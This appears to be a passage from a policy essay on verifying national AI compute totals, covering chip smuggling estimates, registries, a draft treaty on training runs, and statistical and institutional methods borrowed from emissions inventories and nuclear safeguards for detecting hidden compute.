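Customs records can miss a large share of the chips that enter a country. AEI, an American think tank, calculates that domestic production and reported imports account for only half of the chips of all kinds that the United States uses. Many of the rest probably arrive inside phones, computers and servers, which customs officers record as finished goods. An estimate of AI chips therefore has to include the number of imported servers and the number of chips in each.

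Two countries may also record different amounts for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't show how many chips were smuggled.

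### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure, about a third of China's total compute, combines two estimates of the same flow. One is based on court cases and press reports about chips that left legitimate supply chains, and has a median of 530,000. The other is 700,000, based on the number of sellers on the Chinese black market and how much each sells.

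The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling investigators miss. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect between 10 and 80 per cent of it. If they had found 100,000 chips, the number smuggled could be anything from 125,000 to 1 million.

Other estimates are similar, but they are not fully independent. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, put the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 at about 140,000. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, starts from the CNAS figure and estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI also used some of CNAS's assumptions about sellers. One new case can change the results considerably, as when ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors charged people at the server maker Supermicro.

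The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how a ledger might expose missing chips. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found servers with only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centers. The 50,000 missing chips could supply 110 million chip-hours a quarter, almost twice the capacity of the invented country. If Malaysia, where Megaspeed has its data centers, counted the missing chips in its stock, its residual would be too large by that many chip-hours. If the chips went to China, the Chinese stock would be too small. Epoch AI does not treat their diversion as proven, and its model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

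National compute totals would need regular revisions, as emissions inventories do, because investigators often find diverted chips too late for a quarterly account. *5G CATS* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 police arrested the owner of a Californian server business, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In this and similar cases, investigators worked out the route from shipping and payment records months or years after the shipments. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, says its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips, partly because they cover only six months of government records.

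### Idle and old chips

A chip that is legally in the country may not be in use. At the end of 2025, Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory, about 30 per cent of a recent quarter's sales. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave then owned 852,000 H100-equivalents and had 781,000 of them in operation. The other 8 per cent were probably waiting for electrical capacity.

Delays of this length could explain much of the residual in the example. If the 6,000 imported chips each took a full quarter to install, they would account for 6.6 million of the 10 million chip-hours outside the reporting sites. If they took about five weeks, Epoch AI's estimate for CoreWeave in late 2025, they would account for 4.2 million. The regulator could check this by asking importers where the chips were on a given day.

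Retirements currently have little effect on total compute because most chips are new. Epoch AI thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years, but the compute installed in 2025 was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024. If installations had always grown at that rate, a six-year lifetime would give a stock only 5 per cent larger than a three-year one. With constant installations, the stock would be twice as large, so retirement records would be far more important under an agreement that froze chip production.

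### Testing a national estimate

ChinaTalk has estimated China's compute from supply and from demand. The supply-side estimate, in millions of H100-equivalents, adds up as follows.

| Source | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 |
| Domestic production | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies rent | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 |
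| Total | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 |

A colleague made a separate estimate from the compute that China's AI models would need for training and serving users, and also got about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk finds the match encouraging but would be "shocked" if the number were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude. That caution is sensible, since two such uncertain estimates could easily match by luck.

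More than a third of the chips in the total are outside China. A national total based on territory, like an emissions inventory, would exclude those chips and come to about 1.8 million. ChinaTalk acknowledges that American customers could presumably use some of the chips outside China too. If every country counted all the chips its companies could rent, the same chips might appear in several national totals.

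Official figures would not resolve the uncertainty unless they defined how compute was measured. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but only about 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit.

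If the invented country's stock were as uncertain as ChinaTalk's total, its 60 million chip-hours could be anything from 39 to 103 million. Subtracting the 50 million at reporting sites would leave a residual between −11 and 53 million. Such an estimate is useful for showing that a country has far more chips than it admits, but it can't confirm that a residual of 10 million is harmless.

### Registries, customer reports and a draft treaty

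Existing export controls provide few of the missing records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls rely on being able to check who uses a chip after its sale but provide no way to do so. Several proposals would supply part of what a ledger needs.

| Proposal | What it could test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A registry of chip activities at each data center (Scher and Thiergart) | Site sum | Hidden sites; runs split between registries |
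| Customer reports from cloud companies (ChinaTalk) | Names in the site sum; a developer's entries abroad | Companies that use their own chips; cloud companies outside the rule |
| Monitoring of chip shipments | Imports and exports in the national chip stock | Use after delivery |
| Location checks on exported chips | Whether chips stay in the declared country | Who uses them, and whether they run |
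| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Site and national sums; developer sum for larger training runs | Small clusters; total inference; countries outside the treaty |

Scher and Thiergart's registry would supply the records for each data center's row in the compute ledger, but it wouldn't reveal data centers that have no registry. To find hidden capacity, they would track chips rather than search for buildings, because only a few companies make the chips and many small sites could operate as one data center. Baker and colleagues also treat accounting for known data centers and ruling out hidden ones as separate tasks, which correspond to the site sum and the national residual.

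ChinaTalk wants the United States to require cloud companies to identify their customers, under a "Know Your Customer" rule like the one the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. It asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served firms headquartered in China, and none would say. A rule that covered the companies' foreign data centers could provide the missing row for X's 20 units abroad, but only if each report included chip-hours as well as the customer's name.

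Shipment records and location checks would improve the estimate of the chip stock. Fortune (2025) reports that the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. The Chip Security Act, an American bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites the bill and a Reuters report that Nvidia has built location-verification technology.

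One method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it replies to servers in known places. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location, and that the method probably requires more secure chips. Even a secure check would not show whether the chip was idle or busy.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes much further. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require countries to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters' chips, giving their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. Any transfer would require 14 days' notice to the treaty's technical body and its approval. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory until they were installed.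 Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified that they had been destroyed.

These rules would provide a record for every term in the chip-stock formula except the opening stock, which would include chips that owners had bought or smuggled before the treaty began. Scher and colleagues expect large data centers to be easy to find, but think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may become quite difficult to find. If a country failed to find some of its chips in the first 120 days, the later updates could all be consistent with one another and still omit those chips.

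The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is low because a cluster of that size, running at 50 per cent utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Even with this limit, the residual would be ambiguous. If each chip in the example counts as one H100, the 4,600 chips outside the reporting sites could be 285 legal clusters of 16 or one illegal data center.

The treaty would allow continuous monitoring of declared facilities, including power measurements, declarations of the chips' work and reruns of that work. Inspectors could use these together to check the site sum. But the ledger would need much smaller units, because one unit in the example already equals the largest training run the treaty would normally allow. Scher and colleagues also let the technical body use less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, such as military data centers, so some rows might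 contain a total but no list of users.

The treaty's reporting rules would allow only a partial check of the developer sum. Countries would have to report each training run above 10²² operations before it starts, with an estimate of its total operations. A ledger would also need the actual total and each site's share of it. The treaty does not require developers to declare their total inference, so X's 70 units could not be checked if most of them went to serving customers.

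The article on training entitles only the United States and China to information about declared runs. If X trained a model partly in a third country, that country would know how much compute its own data centers delivered but might not receive the figures needed to check the rest of X's declaration.

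## How large a discrepancy must be to matter, and how it is resolved

Measured totals almost never agree exactly, so a regulator has to decide which gaps to pursue. The EU sets no tolerance for comparing inventories with the ETS, but the same regulation sets three tolerances for other purposes. The table lists them as the European Commission adopted them in 2020.

| What the tolerance applies to | Tolerance | What happens above it |
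|---|---|---|
| National fossil fuel consumption, inventory against energy statistics (Article 17) | ±2% | The country gives the figures and explains the difference |
| National emissions of an air pollutant, as reported under two EU laws (Article 15) | ±5% | The country fills in a further table for that pollutant |
| An error that reviewers find in an emissions estimate (Article 31) | 0.05% of national emissions or 500,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, whichever is smaller | The estimate needs a correction |

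A country that exceeds the 2 or 5 per cent tolerance has to supply more information, but it does not have to change its figures. For air pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, it can leave out the extra table if the difference arises because data errors were corrected or because the two laws differ in territory or scope.

The tolerance for errors is much smaller. In a hypothetical country that emits 100 million tonnes a year, 80 million of them from fossil fuel, a 2 per cent difference in fuel corresponds to roughly 1.6 million tonnes. The threshold for correcting an error is 50,000 tonnes, or 0.05 per cent of the total. Nobody can measure a country's emissions that precisely, but reviewers can still use the threshold because they apply it to a specific mistake, such as a wrong emission factor, whose effect they can calculate even if the rest of the total is uncertain.

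The Commission will apply this threshold in reviews in 2027 and 2032, with help from the European Environment Agency and a team of experts. Nobody may review their own country's inventory or one they helped compile. The experts start from the inventories that countries submit on 15 April, send questions by 13 May and give each country two weeks to answer. They then meet for a week to compare cases and draft corrections. A country has 15 days to respond or offer its own revised estimate. The experts visit a country only in exceptional cases. The final reports are due by 30 August.

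The 2027 review covers emissions from 2021 to 2025. If an error exceeds the threshold in only one of those years, the experts correct the others as well, so that the correction doesn't create an artificial jump. Where appropriate, they also check whether a weakness in one country's inventory exists in others. A compute regulator could do the same when it finds an error in counting software, since every developer using that software would misstate its operations.

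Countries can't lower their totals by leaving a category blank, because the Commission estimates any missing data by 31 March in its yearly checks. The country then has until 7 April to comment.

### Testing a gap in compute

Suppose a country's data centers delivered an estimated 100 units of compute in a quarter, and their users declared 95. One unit is 10²⁴ operations. Whether the missing 5 units mean anything depends on the standard error of each figure, which is the typical size of its error. Take 5 units for the delivered compute and 8 for the declarations. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is:

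√(5² + 8²) = √89 ≈ 9.4 units

The gap is about half its standard error. A range of two standard errors on either side, which would contain the true gap about 95 per cent of the time, runs from −14 to +24 units. The declarations could be complete, omit as many as 24 units, or exceed what the data centers delivered, so the test does not justify accusing anyone of under-reporting or announcing that the accounts agree.

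Two standard errors come to 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice the EU's notification threshold. A regulator could flag smaller gaps, but would then wrongly accuse more users. The table's figures are based on the assumption that errors are normally distributed.

| Gap that triggers an alarm | False alarms if nothing is hidden | Chance of detecting 10 hidden units | Chance of detecting 30 hidden units |
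|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 units (1 standard error) | 16% | 52% | 99% |
| 15.5 units (1.645 standard errors) | 5% | 28% | 94% |
| 18.9 units (2 standard errors) | 2% | 17% | 88% |
| 28.3 units (3 standard errors) | 0.1% | 3% | 57% |

With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the regulator would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting hidden compute only if at least 31 units, or 3.3 standard errors, were hidden. To detect 10 units equally reliably, the regulator would have to reduce the standard error of the gap to 3 units. That would require measuring both delivered and declared compute to within about 2 per cent, far tighter than the 30 per cent margin in the AI Act guidelines.

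A percentage tolerance suits emissions statistics because a tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. It suits a limit on individual training runs less well, because the same percentage allows a larger hidden run as total compute grows. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each and 40 per cent utilization, OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁸ operations in a year. A 2 per cent tolerance could then hide a run of 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than four times California's threshold of 10²⁶.

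Article 31's combination of a percentage and a fixed ceiling would work better for compute. For example, a regulator might require developers to correct any known error above 2 per cent or 10²⁴ operations, whichever is smaller. That ceiling would be too low for flagging unexplained gaps, because ordinary measurement error would exceed it almost every quarter.

### Errors that many sites share

A country's total can be more accurate than the figure for any one data center. Suppose 100 sites each deliver one unit, and each site's estimate has an independent error of 10 per cent. Some estimates are too high and others too low, so the error in the total is √100 × 0.1 = 1 unit, or 1 per cent.

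That averaging fails if the sites share an error. If the regulator assumes 44 per cent utilization everywhere and the true average is 40 per cent, every estimate is 10 per cent too high, and so is the total. The error is 10 units, enough to hide or invent a model above the EU threshold. With an independent error r at each of n equal sites and a shared error s, the relative error of the total is:

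√(r²/n + s²)

If each site's figure has an independent error of 10 per cent and all sites share an error of 3 per cent, the error in the total is 3.2 per cent for 100 sites and 3.0 per cent for 10,000. Past a certain point, more meters of the same kind hardly reduce the error, and the regulator would do better to test the utilization it has assumed.

Specialists in nuclear safeguards, the checks that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, routinely separate random errors from systematic ones. Burr, Bonner and colleagues describe estimating both for every measurement method, then using them to calculate the probability of detecting misuse. A compute regulator would need similar estimates for its meters and conversion factors, and nobody has yet produced them for large data centers.

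If the developers assume the same utilization as the regulator, the comparison becomes less useful but appears more precise. In the example of 100 and 95 units, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors would reduce the standard error of the gap from 9.4 to 7 units, because an error in the shared assumption moves both figures in the same direction and partly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

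A regulator can cancel out shared errors that stay constant by comparing the gap from one quarter to the next. Suppose a wrong value for utilization normally makes the gap at the 100 sites 10 units, and one quarter the gap rises to 15. If the only other error is the independent 1 per cent, the increase of 5 units has a standard error of 1.4, so it's very unlikely to be chance. The comparison wouldn't reveal a project that was hidden from the start, because that project would cause no such increase.

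Adding up the gaps over several quarters also helps if the errors are independent from one quarter to the next. Someone who hid 5 units every quarter would add 5 units to the cumulative gap each time, while its standard error would grow only with the square root of the number of quarters. If the standard error for one quarter is 9.4 units, the cumulative gap would reach two standard errors after about 14 quarters. By then the project would have used around 7 × 10²⁵ operations. An error shared across quarters could delay detection indefinitely.

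### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades at plants that handle plutonium as powder or liquid, where they can't simply count objects. Their measure of a discrepancy is material unaccounted for, which ENS's *MUF*, a glossary entry from the European Nuclear Society, defines as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the account books. Over a period:

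material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The formula resembles the one for a country's stock of AI chips, except that here an inspector measures the closing stock instead of calculating it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, also looks for a definite amount, called a significant quantity. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* gives the agency's definition as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kilograms.

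A hypothetical reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the loss would have to be about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. At a plant a hundred times smaller with the same percentage error, they could detect a loss of 2.6 kilograms.

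If the inspectors drew up a balance every month, each balance would cover 667 kilograms, and they could detect a sudden loss of about 22 kilograms. That is a large improvement, but it is still well above 8 kilograms, and a thief who took a little each month could go undetected in the monthly balances. Weekly accounts for individual data centers would have similar advantages and limits.

The safeguards specialist Marvin Miller concluded that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, he thought this mattered because the goals were reasonable standards for judging whether safeguards work. The goals helped make the international system credible and encouraged countries to keep accounts strict enough to deter theft by their own staff or criminals.

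In 1977, an advisory group proposed numerical goals for the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards*, the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements.

Miller's view is better for a limit on training runs. A regulator who based the detection goal on what meters could detect would call the system a success even if a prohibited run was small enough to be hidden by measurement error. Basing the goal on the size of a dangerous run would expose that weakness, and might lead the regulator to add inspections or build better meters. But no one knows how many operations make a model dangerous, whereas physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs.

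Another advantage for nuclear inspectors is that material can be measured again. When a finding is ambiguous, the IAEA often has a plant remeasure its whole physical inventory, which Baker and colleagues note is slow and costly. Inspectors can't remeasure past computing because operations leave no stock behind, though they can recount the chips in a data center and examine any records the operator kept.

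### Balancing the figures or keeping the gap

Statisticians often need a single figure, so they adjust conflicting estimates until they agree. A common method gives the less certain estimate the larger adjustment. With variances (squared standard errors) of 25 for the delivered compute and 64 for the declarations, the gap of 5 units divides like this:

- Delivered compute falls by 5 × 25/89 ≈ 1.4 units, from 100 to 98.6.
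- Declared compute rises by 5 × 64/89 ≈ 3.6 units, from 95 to 98.6.

If the errors are unintentional and independent, 98.6 units is a better estimate than either original figure, with a standard error of 4.2. A government that wanted to forecast electricity demand should use it.

The same adjustment would ruin an investigation. If someone had hidden a run of 5 units, the balanced account would show no gap and would include 3.6 units that nobody had declared. The adjustment would also give users a reason to report vaguely. If their declarations had a standard error of 16 units instead of 8, balancing would add 4.6 of the missing 5 units to them.

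A government can keep both versions if the unadjusted figures and the gap stay on file. EU inventory rules already require something similar. Countries must archive the detailed activity data and emission factors behind each inventory, keep records of how they combined them, and explain why they recalculated earlier years. Reviewers can then trace a change to its cause. In a compute ledger, this would mean keeping the "unexplained" column after publishing a balanced national total.

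### From a question to an inspection

A gap large enough to pursue usually has an innocent explanation, so the easiest response is to ask the operator for one. The operator might find that its log omitted a crashed run, or that it had reported the wrong number format. Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent consultative commission for such questions, like those in arms control, where experts from each side try to resolve ambiguities before they lead to accusations.

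If the explanation holds up, the developer or operator corrects its figure. The EU's procedure is a good model because it involves a stated justification and the same correction in every affected period. A compute developer that already knows the regulator's estimate can revise its declaration to match, so agreement after a correction would prove very little. The regulator should therefore collect declarations before revealing its figures, and give more weight to a correction that comes with records from the time of the run.

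If a discrepancy has no convincing explanation, Baker and colleagues propose a focused investigation of the site, organisation or employees concerned. Inspectors could randomly check more chips and pieces of work, interview more staff or run new technical tests. Doing this everywhere would be too expensive. The prospect of an investigation gives an honest operator a reason to keep good records.

They also describe stronger measures. Automated tests that normally show only whether a developer complies could release more detail. More people could inspect the developer's declarations directly, first its own relevant employees and then, if necessary, inspectors who read its code. In extreme cases, the regulator could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.

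A pause would stop a suspected run on those chips, but it would be expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, turning off 20,000 chips for 30 days would waste about $29 million of computing. With 100 sites of that size and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, pausing automatically after each alarm would shut down about five innocent sites every quarter. A statistical alarm alone can't justify a pause, but an alarm together with a witness or a missing log might.

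An operator could still keep every gap just small enough to be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest imposing part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability, so that a series of doubtful cases still has consequences. This would be hard to defend in a domestic court, where a company could object that nobody had proved a violation. Penalties for refusing to answer questions or admit inspectors are easier to justify, because the refusal is itself a breach and the regulator can prove it. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate is treated as a sign of a substantive violation.

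### Who may see the figures

Someone has to see the data behind both totals to investigate a discrepancy, and secrecy often prevents that. In Handke and Degel's account, inventory compilers without access to detailed ETS reports could tell that two totals differed, but not which plant or fuel caused the difference.

Germany kept the two sets of records in strictly separate databases, and researchers prepared an anonymised comparison between them, according to IZT's *Data exchange between emissions trading and national climate protection reporting*. Anonymised records are enough to find a category with a large gap, but an official with access to the names still has to contact the plant to resolve the gap.

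EU law also keeps some information from the public while letting officials use it. When countries trade emission allocations with one another, the Commission sees the individual prices but publishes only the lowest and the highest. Reviewers are entitled to all the archived information behind an inventory, subject to each country's confidentiality rules.

Critics can argue that secrecy would make reconciliation impossible for compute. Developers guard their models and data, cloud companies guard their customers' names, and governments may not let anyone examine a military data center. A ledger without this information would be of little use.

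Much of this objection applies to the evidence behind the ledger rather than to the ledger itself. An entry lists a few details, such as a site, a period, a customer code and a count of chip-hours, and contains no part of a model. These details are still commercially sensitive, but tax authorities and the ETS handle sensitive figures every year. Checking that an entry is true is harder, because inspectors may need to rerun part of the work. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on secure computers that both sides control and that could release as little as a yes or a no. A no alone wouldn't show an investigator where to start, so the parties would have to agree beforehand on when the computers may release more.

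Customers' privacy is a further problem, since a sample of a hospital's requests to an AI model could contain medical records. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such data for only a few days, storing them in the customer's own country, or letting large customers store their own. They also consider exempting small customers, who would only have to confirm their use. That exemption would make the accounts easier to falsify. A developer could declare that it had served those customers with a large model, but serve them with a somewhat smaller one that they couldn't tell apart, and use the compute it saved for something else.

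### When the reports agree because the reporters do

Collusion is a more serious objection, because it leaves no discrepancy to investigate. Suppose a data center delivers 100 units of compute and its only customer uses 5 of them for a prohibited run. If the operator and the customer both report 95, the reports match. A company that trains models in its own data centers could do this alone, since it writes both reports.

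Baker and colleagues warn that a chipmaker might collude with a developer, especially if both are in the same country. If the chipmaker understated a chip's peak rate by 20 per cent, the declared operations would appear to need 25 per cent more chip time than they really did. A data center could then finish its declared work in 80 per cent of the available time and appear fully occupied, with a fifth of its capacity free. Inspectors could check the chipmaker's figure by comparing the chip with one they already know or, for a more precise check, by taking a chip apart layer by layer and scanning it.

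Independent figures make collusion harder. An uninvolved electricity company will still bill for all the power, and shipping records will still show how many chips arrived. China exposed its falsified coal tests in this way. Each further source forces the conspirators to recruit another organisation or falsify another record. However, the check depends on converting power into operations, and on the error estimates above, that conversion is too uncertain to reveal 5 hidden units.

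The conspirators also have to keep their own staff quiet. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, and Baker and colleagues propose rewards and legal protection for those who report violations. Ordinary secure messaging may not protect an employee whose computer and office are under surveillance, so Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring companies to send relevant employees on regular visits of equal length to a building the inspectors control, so that nobody could tell who had reported something.

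Whistleblower programmes already work in finance. According to Baker and colleagues, the American securities regulator paid about $600 million in rewards in 2023, with each reward worth 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fine. Baker and colleagues are less sure that such programmes would work against a determined government, which might divide the work so that few people understood it and choose those people for their loyalty. The American example offers little reassurance here, since its whistleblowers had a state to protect them. Against a government, intelligence agencies and independent measurements would matter more than the ledger.

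### Final figures and early estimates

Even an honest account of AI compute would be useless for stopping a training run if it took as long as a greenhouse gas inventory. The EU's final inventory for 2025 is due in April 2027, and by then a developer that started in January 2025 could have completed eight training runs of 100 days each. Corrections can take even longer, since the 2027 review could correct an error in emissions from 2021. These delays are acceptable for a climate target that covers several years.

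The EU therefore also produces early estimates. Countries report an approximate, less detailed inventory for the previous year and explain the main changes. The European Environment Agency's *Trends and projections*, published in November 2026, estimates that EU emissions fell by 1.6 per cent in 2025. Eurostat's estimate, published in June, showed a rise of 1 per cent, from 3.31 to 3.34 billion tonnes (Weise, 2026, *EU greenhouse gas emissions rose in 2025, data shows*).

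The Eurostat and European Environment Agency estimates have different scopes, so the difference between them doesn't measure error. EU Reporter's *Climate change* explains that Eurostat includes international transport in each country's total, while UN rules do not. But scope probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The Agency's estimated fall of 1.6 per cent is roughly 50 million tonnes, while Eurostat's total rose by about 30 million. Eurostat's wider scope adds only some 200 to 300 million tonnes, and those emissions would have had to grow by about 80 million in one year to account for the difference. Analysts can measure the error in the Agency's estimate once the final inventory appears.

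Facility data published sooner can be less reliable. ETC-CM (2025), a research centre that supports the agency, found that the July 2025 ETS dataset was incomplete. The agency's public database needed extra updates in August and September, and the checks included deleting duplicate entries for installations. Anyone who had compared the July figures with another source might have investigated a discrepancy caused only by flaws in the database.

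With a compute account, a regulator could ask questions based on weekly or monthly estimates, then wait for corrected figures before imposing a penalty. Baker and colleagues expect the cost to rise roughly in proportion to the frequency of the checks, so daily checks would cost about 90 times as much as quarterly ones. They doubt that saving a few hours is worth much when officials would need days to decide what to do. For a 100-day run, a monthly account would leave time to intervene, provided the regulator could tell that the gap was more than measurement error.
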